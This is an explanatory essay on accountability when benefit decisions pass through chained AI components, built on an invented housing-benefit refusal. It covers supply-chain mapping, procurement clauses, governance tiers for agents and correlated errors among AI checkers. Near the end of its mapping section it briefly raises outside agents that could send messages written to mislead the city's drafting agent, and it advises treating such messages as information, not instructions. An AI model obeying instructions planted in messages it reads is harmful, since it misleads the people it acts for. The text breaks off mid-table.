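# Accountability and human understanding when AI decisions are spread across many systems

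## What it means for a decision to have no single maker

Public bodies and companies increasingly combine the outputs of several automated systems to make decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or an insurance payout. One program reads the documents, another scores the risk, a language model writes up the case and a member of staff signs it. Each of these is a component, meaning any model, data service, rule or person whose output feeds the decision. A decision chain is all the components that together produce one decision, including any loops and parallel branches. Several organisations often run parts of the same chain, and the chain can produce a decision without anyone in them deciding anything in the ordinary sense of weighing the facts and reaching a conclusion.

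When a decision has no single maker, it is hard to say who should answer for a wrong result, and hard for anyone, including the staff who run the chain, to understand how a result came about. Neither difficulty began with AI. Political theorists were writing about government departments in these terms by 1980, and philosophers of computing took up the subject for software in the 1990s. But who supplies the parts has changed. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) observes that in the early 2020s it was reasonable to build accountability around the team or company that developed an application, because the application relied on little besides cloud services and standard code libraries. An application built on a large language model usually depends on another company's model, which that company may revise without announcing a schedule.

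### A refused housing-benefit claim

In this invented case, a city in the European Union handles 1,000 claims for housing benefit a day. The city bought a document reader, software that extracts each claimant's income from scanned paperwork. An outside company supplies a fraud score for every claim. An AI agent built on a language model drafts the finding, the written statement of facts and reasons that goes on the file. A fixed rule proposes refusal if the income is over the limit or the fraud score is high. About 200 claims a day meet that condition, and four caseworkers sign the refusals, about 50 each.

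One claimant has an income of 1,090 euros, but the document reader outputs 1,900. The income limit lies between the two figures, so the rule proposes refusal. The draft finding gives the income as 1,900 euros, and a caseworker signs it. The document reader transposes two digits, but nothing else malfunctions. The rule runs as written, the draft matches its input, and the signed finding agrees with the figure on the caseworker's screen.

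### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People use these words almost interchangeably in everyday speech, and scholars are not much more consistent. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term.

Much recent work on algorithms takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify what it did to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and that judgment can have consequences for the actor. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure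 redress without any formal power to punish. If there is no possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information.

In the housing case the city is the actor, and a court that hears the claimant's appeal is one possible forum. The city has to tell the court how it reached the refusal. The court can ask where the figure of 1,900 came from and why nobody compared it with the payslip, and it can overturn the decision. If the city had instead published its refusal rule and a list of its suppliers online, that would be transparency. Bovens regards transparency as a prerequisite of accountability and not a form of it, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what the city publishes.

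Being responsible for an outcome means fairly deserving credit or blame for it, or having the task of preventing or repairing it. Cranefield and Oren describe the first kind of responsibility as backward-looking and the second as forward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility for the misread income lies with whoever in the benefits office has the job of checking the document reader's output, if anyone does. Blame is harder to place. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) gives the usual conditions for it, which are that a person's acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and that the person did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. The caseworker's signature was a cause of the refusal, but the caseworker did not know that the figure was wrong. Whether that ignorance is an excuse depends on whether someone with 50 files to sign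 that day had the time and the means to open the payslip.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate. A legal system can impose liability without proof of fault, which lawyers call strict liability. If the claimant fell behind with the rent because of the refusal, strict liability could make the city pay even though no individual had been careless.

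Responsibility, accountability and liability can therefore easily fall on different parties. The company that made the document reader may bear much of the responsibility for the misreading, yet the claimant may have no forum in which to question it, and its contract with the city may exclude liability. The head of the benefits office may have to answer to the city council for a claim they never saw. Cooper and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since a person's position in the hierarchy or ability to give an explanation can be reason enough to make them accountable. Thompson is more wary of separating accountability from responsibility. If people have to answer for things they could not reasonably have thought were theirs, the threat of having to answer stops encouraging them to act well.

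### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or the whole collective. Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility, and defended a personal approach that considers what each official caused and how freely and knowingly they acted.

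In his later essay, Thompson explains that if only the organisation is held responsible, either all its members are equally to blame or none are, whatever each of them did, and individuals still bear the penalties in the end. He does not object to holding organisations responsible as well. He also thinks that personal responsibility extends further than a crude statement of the problem suggests, if the outcome is described narrowly enough. Nobody in particular caused the environmental harm from a massive oil spill, but particular people may have failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Likewise, in the housing case, saying that the benefits system failed identifies no one, whereas saying that nobody arranged for the extracted income to be compared with the payslip identifies the few people who bought and installed the document reader. Ignorance is a weak excuse for them,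 because Thompson expects competent officials to anticipate common patterns of fault, and a misread digit is surely one of those.

Even so, Thompson concedes that the damage from a large disaster can exceed the total for which individuals could reasonably take the blame. He therefore proposes naming overseers in advance, with a specific duty to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. He notes the irony that this remedy for the problem of many hands adds more hands, though their duties are more precisely defined.

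Bovens distinguishes four strategies a forum can use to address the same problem. A court can hold the organisation to account as a single body, without working out who did what. It can start with the highest official and leave the rest to internal discipline. It can pick any member and make that person answer for everything, which is quick but usually unjust, except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution, which Bovens considers morally the most adequate.

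All four strategies assume that the many hands belong to one organisation, but in a decision chain they often don't. The makers of the document reader and the fraud score work outside the city's chain of command, so the mayor cannot give them orders. A court can still treat the city as a single body and demand an explanation, but the city may not have one, because the people who could explain the fraud score work elsewhere. Some philosophers argue that learning machines also create a responsibility gap, where no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm because no one could foresee or control the machine's behaviour. The problem of many hands arises even when each step was foreseeable to someone.

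### Four barriers to accountability in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing was weakening accountability and identified four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues re-examined these barriers for machine learning.

The problem of many hands already had several layers in 1996. No one in a software firm makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can have hidden faults. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, formulate the task, train the model, select the best version and monitor it in use. It also lets a small company adapt a large firm's pre-trained model, so that one component of a system is itself the product of many hands. The same problem recurs in every component of a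 decision chain. The city's document reader, fraud score and drafting agent may each rest on a general-purpose model trained by another company. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through such layers as a technical challenge that people can address, not as a limit on what can be known.

"Bugs" is the habit of treating errors as a natural hazard of software for which no one is to blame. The excuse is more plausible for statistical models, which everyone expects to be wrong some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94 per cent accuracy. While it performs as promised, its developers can dismiss each missed tumour as expected error, and if accuracy falls they can call the decline a bug. In a decision chain, every supplier can make this argument about its own part. If the document reader misreads one income in a hundred, which means ten claims a day in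 the city, its supplier may still be well within the contract. But nobody has promised an error rate for the refusals, which is the only rate that matters to claimants.

Blaming the computer works as an evasion because people who have found one explanation for a mishap tend to stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the harm but intended nothing. In a chain of systems there are more things to blame, since the operator of each component can point to the one before it. There is also often a person to blame. Cooper and colleagues describe manufacturers who shift the blame to the human user, and cite accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. Percy and d'Avila Garcez give the example of a therapist who supervises several chatbots at once and must step in when one produces a dangerous reply. The therapist takes on the responsibility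 without gaining any real power over the outcome. A caseworker who signs 50 refusals a day is in much the same position.

Ownership without liability describes an industry that claims strong property rights in its products while disclaiming responsibility for what they do. Suppliers invoke trade secrets to keep auditors out, and their standard terms exclude liability. A determined customer can negotiate with one supplier, but the city has at least two, and they probably have subcontractors. Somewhere along this supply chain the city reaches its accountability horizon, the point beyond which it cannot see who is involved or what they do.

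Chaining systems together most worsens two barriers to accountability, the problem of many hands and ownership without liability, because each added component brings in more people and often another contract. Excusing errors as statistical and describing machines as intelligent weaken accountability even when one organisation runs one model.

### The forms a decision chain takes

How hard these barriers are to overcome depends partly on how the components connect. A handoff occurs when one component passes information or a task to another. In a fixed pipeline, the handoffs happen in the same order every time, so the designers can list them beforehand. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends structured handoffs, in which a component fills in set fields such as a claim number, a date and an amount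 instead of writing free text. The receiving component can then stop when a field is empty. This catches omissions better than errors, because a wrong value, such as an income of 1,900, can still be in the correct format.

Buying in a service changes who controls that component, whatever the order of the steps. The organisation that supplies an AI system is its provider, and the one that uses it under its own authority is the deployer. The city deploys a fraud score but receives only a number, while the provider can see the model, the training data and the reasons for any change to them. Organisations can now also buy entire agents as a service, and the supplier's engineers sometimes work on site to fit the agent to the customer's systems.

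An AI agent is a model set up to plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Reid and colleagues require this loop, so they do not count a language model that turns a file into a draft in a single pass. The city's drafting component qualifies because it can query the benefit records, take in the result and query again before it writes. The city is its principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts.

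Several agents can also work as a team under an orchestrator, which assigns them tasks and combines their results. The AI company Anthropic built its research system this way, with a lead agent that delegates to specialised subagents working in parallel. The sequence of handoffs can differ from case to case, so a diagram drawn beforehand won't show which ones took place. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* also warns that after several handoffs through an orchestrator, critical details are often lost or survive only in summary.

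Teams of this kind are still less common than the attention they get might suggest. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents across business functions by design. Customer-facing systems were mostly tightly scoped, sometimes with a router that passed each query to one specialist agent. The housing case is of this more ordinary sort, a fixed pipeline with two bought-in components and one agent. The income figure and the fraud score arrive on parallel branches that meet at the rule.

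### Four things a person may want to understand

People who ask for an explanation of a decision can want different things. Bovens describes the problem of many eyes, in which a public body answers to several forums at once, and each wants different information and applies its own criteria. For a decision chain, it helps to separate the questions of what happened, why it happened, what would have changed the result, and whether the result was justified. Good documentation of every component does not by itself answer any of these questions.

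Establishing what happened requires a trace, the step-by-step record of what each component received, produced and did. The city could know the design, training data and measured accuracy of its document reader and still not know that it output 1,900 on this claim. Reid and colleagues point out that when work passes between agents, the information is often scattered among them, and no single record contains all of it. Bought-in services make this worse, because each organisation's logs normally cover only its own systems.

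Examining any one component may not explain why a decision was made. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes on an accurate request that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes, as is usually the case, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Someone who inspected either agent alone would find little to correct, because the problem was the information missing from the handoff. In the housing case, a misread digit explains why the figure was wrong, but not why the error passed through two more components and was signed off.

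The claimant probably cares most about what would have changed the result, which depends on how the components combine. Correcting the income to 1,090 euros reverses the refusal if the fraud score was low, but not if it was high, because the rule refuses on either ground. If the fraud-score company uses the extracted income in its own calculation, however, the correction might also lower the score. Even a thorough description of the document reader cannot show which of these situations the claimant is in.

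Even a perfect trace would not settle whether the refusal was justified, because that depends on whether the reasons for it were good ones. Here the trace would at least expose a false premise, since the city refused the claim for an income the claimant did not have. Suppose another claimant's income really is under the limit, but their fraud score is high. Every component works to specification, the trace is complete, and the rule proposes refusal. Whether a high score from an outside company is an acceptable ground for denying someone housing benefit depends on the law and on what the city can defend in court, neither of which is a property of the fraud model. The model's accuracy figures describe its performance over many claims, so they cannot show that this particular person did anything wrong.

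## Mapping who controls and who can see each part

To keep a decision chain accountable, someone first has to identify its parts, who controls each one and who can see how it works. These aren't always the same people. The city can switch off its document reader without knowing how the software processes a payslip. The company that supplies the fraud score understands its own model, but may not know that a high score alone can lead to someone losing their housing benefit.

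### How to draw the map

Mapping takes four steps:

1. List every component, including the fixed rules and the people. It helps to start from one finished decision and work backwards, asking where each fact in it came from, because design documents can leave out components that staff added later.
2. For each component, record who runs it, who can change it, who can inspect it and who can stop it. Enter a particular post or team, since an entry such as "the city" gives nobody to call.
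3. Draw the data flows, with an arrow for every piece of information that passes from one component to another, including any that travel back.
4. Mark, for each party, the point beyond which it cannot see.

The list in the first step could become very long. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites an analysis which found that Caffe, a toolkit for building machine-learning models, depended on more than 130 software libraries. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) suggests setting priorities by separating the parts that shape the outcome from those that someone could replace without affecting it. By that test, a company that only rents server space to the city matters less, because moving to another host would not change any refusals, although the host could still take the system offline. Libraries are a harder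 case, since a flaw in one can make a model misclassify its input. The city does not need to list every library itself, but it should know whether the supplier does.

For the second step, who can change a component depends largely on how the city bought it. Brown sets out seven arrangements, drawn from work at the Centre for European Policy Studies. An organisation that builds a system in-house has the most control. If a developer hands over a model and the customer retrains it, control moves to the customer, and the developer knows less about what the model does. If the customer only sends queries to the developer's servers, the developer keeps control, and the customer may lack the expertise to monitor the model or correct its errors. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a party that modifies a system may also become its provider under the EU's AI Act.

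A diagram of the data flows can expose a weakness that a list of components would not. In the housing case, the figure of 1,900 euros goes from the document reader to the refusal rule, the drafting agent and the caseworker's screen. The payslip itself goes only to the document reader, unless a caseworker opens the file. A caseworker who checks the draft finding against the screen therefore sees the same misread figure in both, so the comparison can't reveal the error.

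The map may also need an arrow from the city back to the fraud-score company. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI companies often use the data customers send them to refine their models, which makes the customers part of the production process. If the city reports its refusals to the company, and the company trains on them, the mistaken refusal could affect how the model scores later claimants.

### The housing case as a table

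Suppose the city runs the document reader on its own servers, and its IT team built the drafting agent on a language model that an AI company runs remotely. The second step gives this table. The last two columns cover only people who work for the city. "Inspect" means seeing how a component works, not just what it outputs.

| Component | Who runs it | Who can change it | Who in the city can inspect it | Who in the city can stop it |
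|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | IT team | Supplier | *Empty* | IT team |
| Fraud score | Fraud-score company | Fraud-score company | *Empty* | *Empty* |
| Language model | AI company | AI company | *Empty* | IT team |
| Drafting agent's instructions and tools | IT team | IT team | IT team | IT team |
| Refusal rule | IT team | Head of benefits | Head of benefits | Head of benefits |
| Caseworkers' review | Benefits office | Head of benefits | Head of benefits | Head of benefits |

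Three of the four empty cells concern inspection, and the fourth is the power to stop the fraud score. The city could end its subscription tomorrow, but the refusal rule needs a score for every claim, so it would not run for any of the day's 1,000 claimants. Because a contract can't fill this cell, the city has to rewrite the rule so that it works without a score, and decide who may switch it to that mode.

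The column for changes has an entry for every component, but three of those entries are outside companies. Each of those companies can change how the city decides claims without anyone at the city doing anything.

### Why no single party may be able to answer

Software firms have long built products out of other people's parts. Cobbe and colleagues consider it new that each company now keeps running its own part and sells access to it, so that data flows connect the companies. They give the example of a home thermostat that adjusts itself using data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own. They call such an arrangement an algorithmic supply chain when its actors together produce what an AI system does. These actors may not know of one another, and they need not have agreed to work towards the result.

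Responsibility in such a chain is spread out along with control, and usually no one controls the whole. Some companies provide only supporting services while others largely determine the outcome, so Cobbe and colleagues do not conclude that everyone is equally responsible. A forum that questions the wrong party will learn little. The AI company could describe in detail how it trained its language model and still be unable to tell a court why the city refused this claim. The people involved may also assume that the problem is someone else's. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners, who consistently acknowledged harms but saw dealing with them as another person's job.

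The members of the chain can also change from case to case. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video system that detects a face, sends it to a separate recognition service and, depending on the response, alerts a third system. If the video system detects no face, the other two are not involved. It may not be fully clear who contributed until there is a result. But relationships between particular pairs of companies tend to last longer, so a map made in advance is still useful for identifying possible contributors, who can then be checked against the record of the individual case.

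The accountability horizon makes this mapping harder. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that an organisation can generally identify those it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further on, but often nobody beyond that. Their estimate is a generalisation rather than a measurement, but it fits the housing case. The city knows the fraud-score company and might learn where it buys its data, but probably not where the data sellers got theirs. The AI company sees requests to draft text and may not know that they concern housing benefit, while the claimant sees a letter from the city. Because each party has a different horizon, the fourth step has to be repeated for each.

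Assessing a component's risk properly requires knowing both how it was made and how it is used. Suppliers often don't know how customers use it, and customers don't know how it was made, so knowing who is in the chain would not be enough. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk assessment, on which the EU's AI Act relies heavily, is arguably unsuited to these supply chains. That seems too strong for a component with one known purpose. For example, a company that sells fraud scores to benefits offices can find out how the offices use them. The conclusion is much more convincing for a general-purpose language model, because its supplier can't study every use that customers find for it.

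Selling AI as a service preserves this ignorance and gives the supplier lasting control. The customer's program sends a request to the supplier's servers, which return an answer, and the customer pays per request. The supplier usually offers standard terms and asks few questions about who the customer is or what the service will be used for. It can reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will. Customers rarely have the leverage to object, because the supplier has many of them and each may depend on it for something essential.

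Supply chains that cross borders also make the law harder to apply to some of the work. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of labelling training data, which companies often outsource to low-paid workers in poorer countries, where weaker privacy and labour laws can reduce cost and legal risk. Some laws, including the AI Act, apply to companies abroad, but enforcing them there is difficult. If the workers who labelled sample payslips for the document reader made systematic mistakes, the city might have to trace those mistakes through two contractors and a foreign legal system.

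A review of the paper on the legal website Jotwell concludes that it may be impossible to identify which organisation, or even which combination of them, caused a given output. Cooper and colleagues were more hopeful about tracing harm through layers of software. The housing case gives some support to each view. Anyone who opens the payslip can trace the misread income in a minute. The city cannot work out alone whether the correct income would have changed the fraud score, but the fraud-score company could probably find out by running the claim again. In this case, the obstacle is access to the component, and a customer can bargain for access.

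### What a contract can fill

Public bodies in the EU don't have to draft such terms from scratch. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a voluntary template for buying systems from outside suppliers. Several of the clauses bear directly on the table:

| Gap | What the supplier would have to do |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Hand over technical documentation good enough for the buyer or a third party to assess compliance, and test the system in the buyer's own environment on request |
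| Inspection of a single result (optional) | Supply the information needed to explain a particular output, and let the buyer share it with the person affected |
| Power to stop | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse an output, or halt the system safely |
| Faults | Correct any breach of the clauses immediately and tell the buyer |
| Data flowing back | Use the buyer's data only to perform the contract, unless the parties agree otherwise |

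The city most needs the fraud-score company to agree to the optional clause on explaining outputs, which is easy to remove in negotiation. A separate option gives the buyer access to logs as the system produces them.

The template requires the supplier to update its technical documentation at least whenever it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change to the system's intended purpose, or a change that the supplier did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the clauses. A routine update to the document reader could fall outside this definition and still alter how it reads smudged digits. The city should therefore add a term requiring notice of every new version, with time to test it on old claims before it goes live. Brown reports a similar proposal from researchers at Stanford, who want developers to notify all downstream users when they update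 or withdraw a model. Developers can't easily track those users when anyone can download the model, but a company that bills its customers for each request already has a list of them.

Sanchez-Graells points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the Commission's shorter template for lower-risk systems gives buyers no default terms on corrective action or on compliance and audit, and that some of these terms are optional even in the high-risk template. Only the high-risk template has detailed audit provisions, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

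Even a generous contract binds only the company that signs it. If the document reader contains another firm's model, its supplier can't hand over training records it never received. The city can ask the supplier to list its subcontractors, report changes to the list, and promise to secure the same inspection rights from each of them. A small firm that badly wants the city's business may agree. The AI company behind the drafting agent is more likely to point to its standard terms, so that cell will probably stay empty unless a law requires the company to give access.

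### Acting on the large providers

Regulators may be able to succeed where individual customers can't, because many supply chains run through the same few companies. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2023 that these chains were consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In one chain they sketch, a single provider supplies infrastructure to one AI service, sells an AI service to another cloud company, and hosts the finished application. In *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* (2023), a University of Cambridge interview about the research, Cobbe calls for lawmakers to consider intervening in how these companies develop and release the technology. Brown suggests that regulators should consider who is best placed to address each risk and give that party an incentive to do so.

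If the law required large providers to announce every change to a model, every customer, including those with no bargaining power, would benefit without having to negotiate for notice. The reviewer for Jotwell warns that large companies have the resources to influence the rules that govern them, and that rules written with large companies in mind can keep smaller competitors out.

Regulating the largest providers also has limited effect because a provider can be widely used without determining the result. A cloud company may host half of a city's systems without affecting a single decision. In the housing case, a duty on the largest providers might let the city see more of the language model, but the error came from a specialist supplier's document reader. Such regulation is a good way to make widely used components easier to inspect, but it won't enable any one party to explain the whole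 refusal.

### Three tiers of control over agents

The table covers each component separately. When several AI agents interact, an organisation also needs to know what authority it has over the interaction. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent and can use nearly all the controls. It can decide what each agent may do, fix the format of the handoffs, test the agents together and shut them all down. This tier applies even if an outside company runs the underlying model. Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and that company as jointly deploying one agent.

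Under **federated governance**, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, which may come from the participants or from a go-between such as an online marketplace. Each organisation can still limit its own agent's permissions, filter the data the agent sends out and require a person to approve large commitments. It can also test its agent against imitations of the others, though these may not behave like the real ones. It can't inspect the other organisations' agents, and it can't undo a binding commitment or take back shared data on its own. The participants have to agree on what words such as "authorised" mean and how to test the whole system, combine their records and resolve disputes.

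In **open environments**, agents interact with no common authority. The deployer can keep its agent's tasks and tools narrow, treat everything that arrives from outside as untrusted, cap the agent's actions and spending, or stay out altogether. It can't make a stranger's agent identify itself or stop a failure spreading through other people's systems. Reid and colleagues expect some protection from voluntary standards and public infrastructure, but most of this was immature when they wrote in August 2026.

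The city's table has four empty cells, even though the city has only one agent and so appears to belong to the first tier, in which it would govern everything. The tiers describe authority over agents and the links between them, and neither the document reader nor the fraud score is an agent in Reid and colleagues' sense. An organisation that knew only its tier could easily overestimate its control, so it needs the table as well.

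### How maps go wrong

A new map can already be wrong, most often because it leaves out a supplier's own suppliers. Brown gives the example of a hospital that buys a tool for finding signs of cancer in X-rays. The tool also transcribes doctors' spoken comments, using a voice-recognition model that the tool's developer bought from another company. A hospital that listed only the tool would miss that company. If two components that look unrelated on the map fail or change on the same day, they may share a hidden supplier. For example, if the city's document reader and fraud score both go down one afternoon, they may well depend on the same cloud service or model. Another sign of a hidden supplier is that a known supplier can't answer a question about its own product without first consulting a company that isn't on the map.

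An accurate map can also go out of date when a supplier updates a model without telling anyone. Cobbe and colleagues warn that customers may not notice a problem upstream until their own system starts behaving unexpectedly. The city can look for unexpected changes in its daily totals. The rule normally proposes about 200 refusals from 1,000 claims a day. If each claim independently had a one-in-five chance of refusal, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 13, so a sudden rise to 260 would almost certainly not be chance, though it might reflect a real change in who is applying. To check whether the system has changed, the city can run a fixed set of old claims through it every week. If the same documents start to produce different incomes or scores, something inside a component has changed. For the drafting agent, staff should compare the facts and conclusions rather than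 the phrasing, because a language model may word the same finding differently each time.

The third mistake is to assume that the system will deal only with people. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers may gain an extra agent when one of those people starts using an agent. Suppose the city lets its drafting agent email claimants about missing documents, and a claimant has a personal AI assistant that answers email. The two agents then exchange messages, but the city governs only one of them. If the claimant has logged in and accepted terms that cover such assistants, the arrangement may count as federated. If anyone can write in, the city is operating in an open environment. Reid and colleagues describe entering a new tier as the deploying organisation's choice, but here the claimant has in effect made that choice for the city.

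This change is difficult to detect, because nobody can force an agent to declare itself and capable agents increasingly pass the tests that websites use to screen out machines. The most likely clues are detailed replies that arrive within seconds at three in the morning, or dozens of claimants phrasing their answers in almost the same way. Such clues are reason enough to add claimants' agents to the map, to treat incoming messages as information and never as instructions, and to check what the drafting agent could do if a message were written to mislead it. They don't prove that a claimant is using an agent, and a claimant who does use one has not necessarily done anything wrong.

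## Testing the whole system, not only its parts

A city that has mapped its decision chain knows who controls each component, but not how often the components together get a claim wrong. Components that each pass their own tests can still produce an unsound decision.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose the document reader, the fraud score and the drafting agent are each right on 98 per cent of claims, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another. The chance that all three are right on a given claim is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1 per cent. Each component errs on 20 of the city's 1,000 claims a day, but about 59 claims have at least one error.

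Not all of these errors lead to a wrong decision. If the document reader outputs 790 euros for an income of 700, the rule still gives the right result. The calculation also leaves out failures in which every component is right by its own standard, as in the travel booking from the wrong airport. And it assumes all claims are equally difficult, but a crumpled payslip might cause errors in both the document reader and the drafting agent. The number of claims with an error could range from 20 a day, if the three components always failed on the same claims, to 60, if no two ever failed on the same claim.

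Shared failures therefore reduce the number of affected claims when components simply follow one another, but they cause harm when one component is meant to catch another's mistakes.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose the city adds two automated checkers, each of which misses 10 per cent of errors. If the misses are independent, only 1 per cent of errors get past both, which is about three claims in a five-day week. But the checkers may have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If each checker misses a share p of errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

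p² + r × p(1 − p)

When r = 0, the two checkers miss errors independently, and when r = 1, the second checker adds nothing. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.6, the share of errors that both checkers miss is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064. This is 6.4 per cent of errors, or about 19 claims a week.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for two checkers with different error rates. It points out that two checkers can never jointly miss more than the better one misses alone. If one checker misses 10 per cent and the other 5 per cent, their joint misses are 0.5 per cent if they err independently, but could be as high as 5 per cent if they don't.

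The formula ignores false alarms and assumes that someone acts on every alert. It also uses one correlation for every kind of error, which can be badly misleading. For example, two checkers that see only the extracted income would both miss the error in the housing claimant's case every time. Giving one of them the payslip would help more than adding a third checker.

### Evidence that language models err together

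Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 per cent. On a second set of 12,032 questions and 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

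Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even when their makers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Buying both would have given a customer almost no variety in those answers.

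These percentages describe which wrong answer two models give once both are wrong. The r in the formula concerns how often both are wrong at once, which Kohli (2026) measured directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the 0.6 in the housing example is at the pessimistic end. At 0.39, the city's two checkers would both miss 4.5 per cent of errors, or about 13 claims a week.

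Kohli also calculated how many independent votes such a panel is equivalent to. The formula for n judges with average correlation r is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which gives about 2.2 for nine judges at 0.39. Adding more similar judges would never raise the number to 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and its best member on 71.8 per cent. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

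Kohli's judges predate the current generation of models, but later work on other tasks has similar findings. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one of the 15 answered 98.4 per cent of the questions correctly, but no vote could reliably pick out the right answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge and finds that both make errors on the same items, though the human raters may themselves have disagreed on some of these.

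Choosing checkers from different model families may do little to stop them from accepting the same false statements. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge from each model's internal activity whether statements were true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, that share rose slightly.

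The small gain follows from the formula. For the city's checkers, the same fall in correlation would cut joint misses from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent of errors. Halving each checker's own miss rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would cut them to 2.0 per cent. The city should therefore put accuracy first when choosing checkers and treat having different makers as a modest bonus.

Measuring shared errors normally requires the right answers, which nobody has for today's claims. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that works without them. The tester gives each checker two opposite statements separately, such as "this income is over the limit" and "this income is not over the limit". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two checkers both accept both statements, they must share an error. The number of such cases is a minimum count of shared errors, because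 the test cannot detect checkers that are consistently wrong. For example, a checker that wrongly read the income as 1,900 would accept the first statement, reject the second and pass.

### When the same model refuses someone everywhere

Shared errors also matter beyond a single decision chain. Suppose the fraud-score company also supplies a housing association and a bank, and its model wrongly gives 2 per cent of honest people a high score. With three independent models with that error rate, about eight honest people in a million would get a high score from all three, compared with 20,000 with one shared model.

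Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one model by many decision-makers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can make employers collectively worse off, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors asked whether systems with shared components would repeatedly fail the same people. In the extreme case, called systemic exclusion, every employer rejects the same applicant.

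Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions, letting each employer interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent would get no interview. When each employer used a language model drawn at random from a set of 20, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure may overstate the harm. But it suggests that applicants get far fewer than 20 separate chances, even when there are 20 models in use.

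Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of the researchers behind the simulation, had earlier argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because employers still fill their vacancies and applicants whom the shared model favours can choose between several offers. In the simulation, successful applicants did get jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model. These advantages don't extend to the housing case, because a claimant can't choose between cities' offers of housing benefit and a wrongful refusal doesn't free a place for someone else.

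### Fair components in an unfair system

Combining components can reduce fairness as well as accuracy. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that classifiers that are each fair alone need not form a fair system. They used two common notions of fairness: individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of each outcome, and group fairness, which compares the average treatment of whole groups.

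The housing rule refuses a claim on either of two grounds. Suppose two screening tools supply those grounds, everyone below is in fact entitled to the benefit, and the tools' flags are independent for any one person:

| Claimants | Flagged by each tool | Refused because at least one tool flags them |
|---|---|---|
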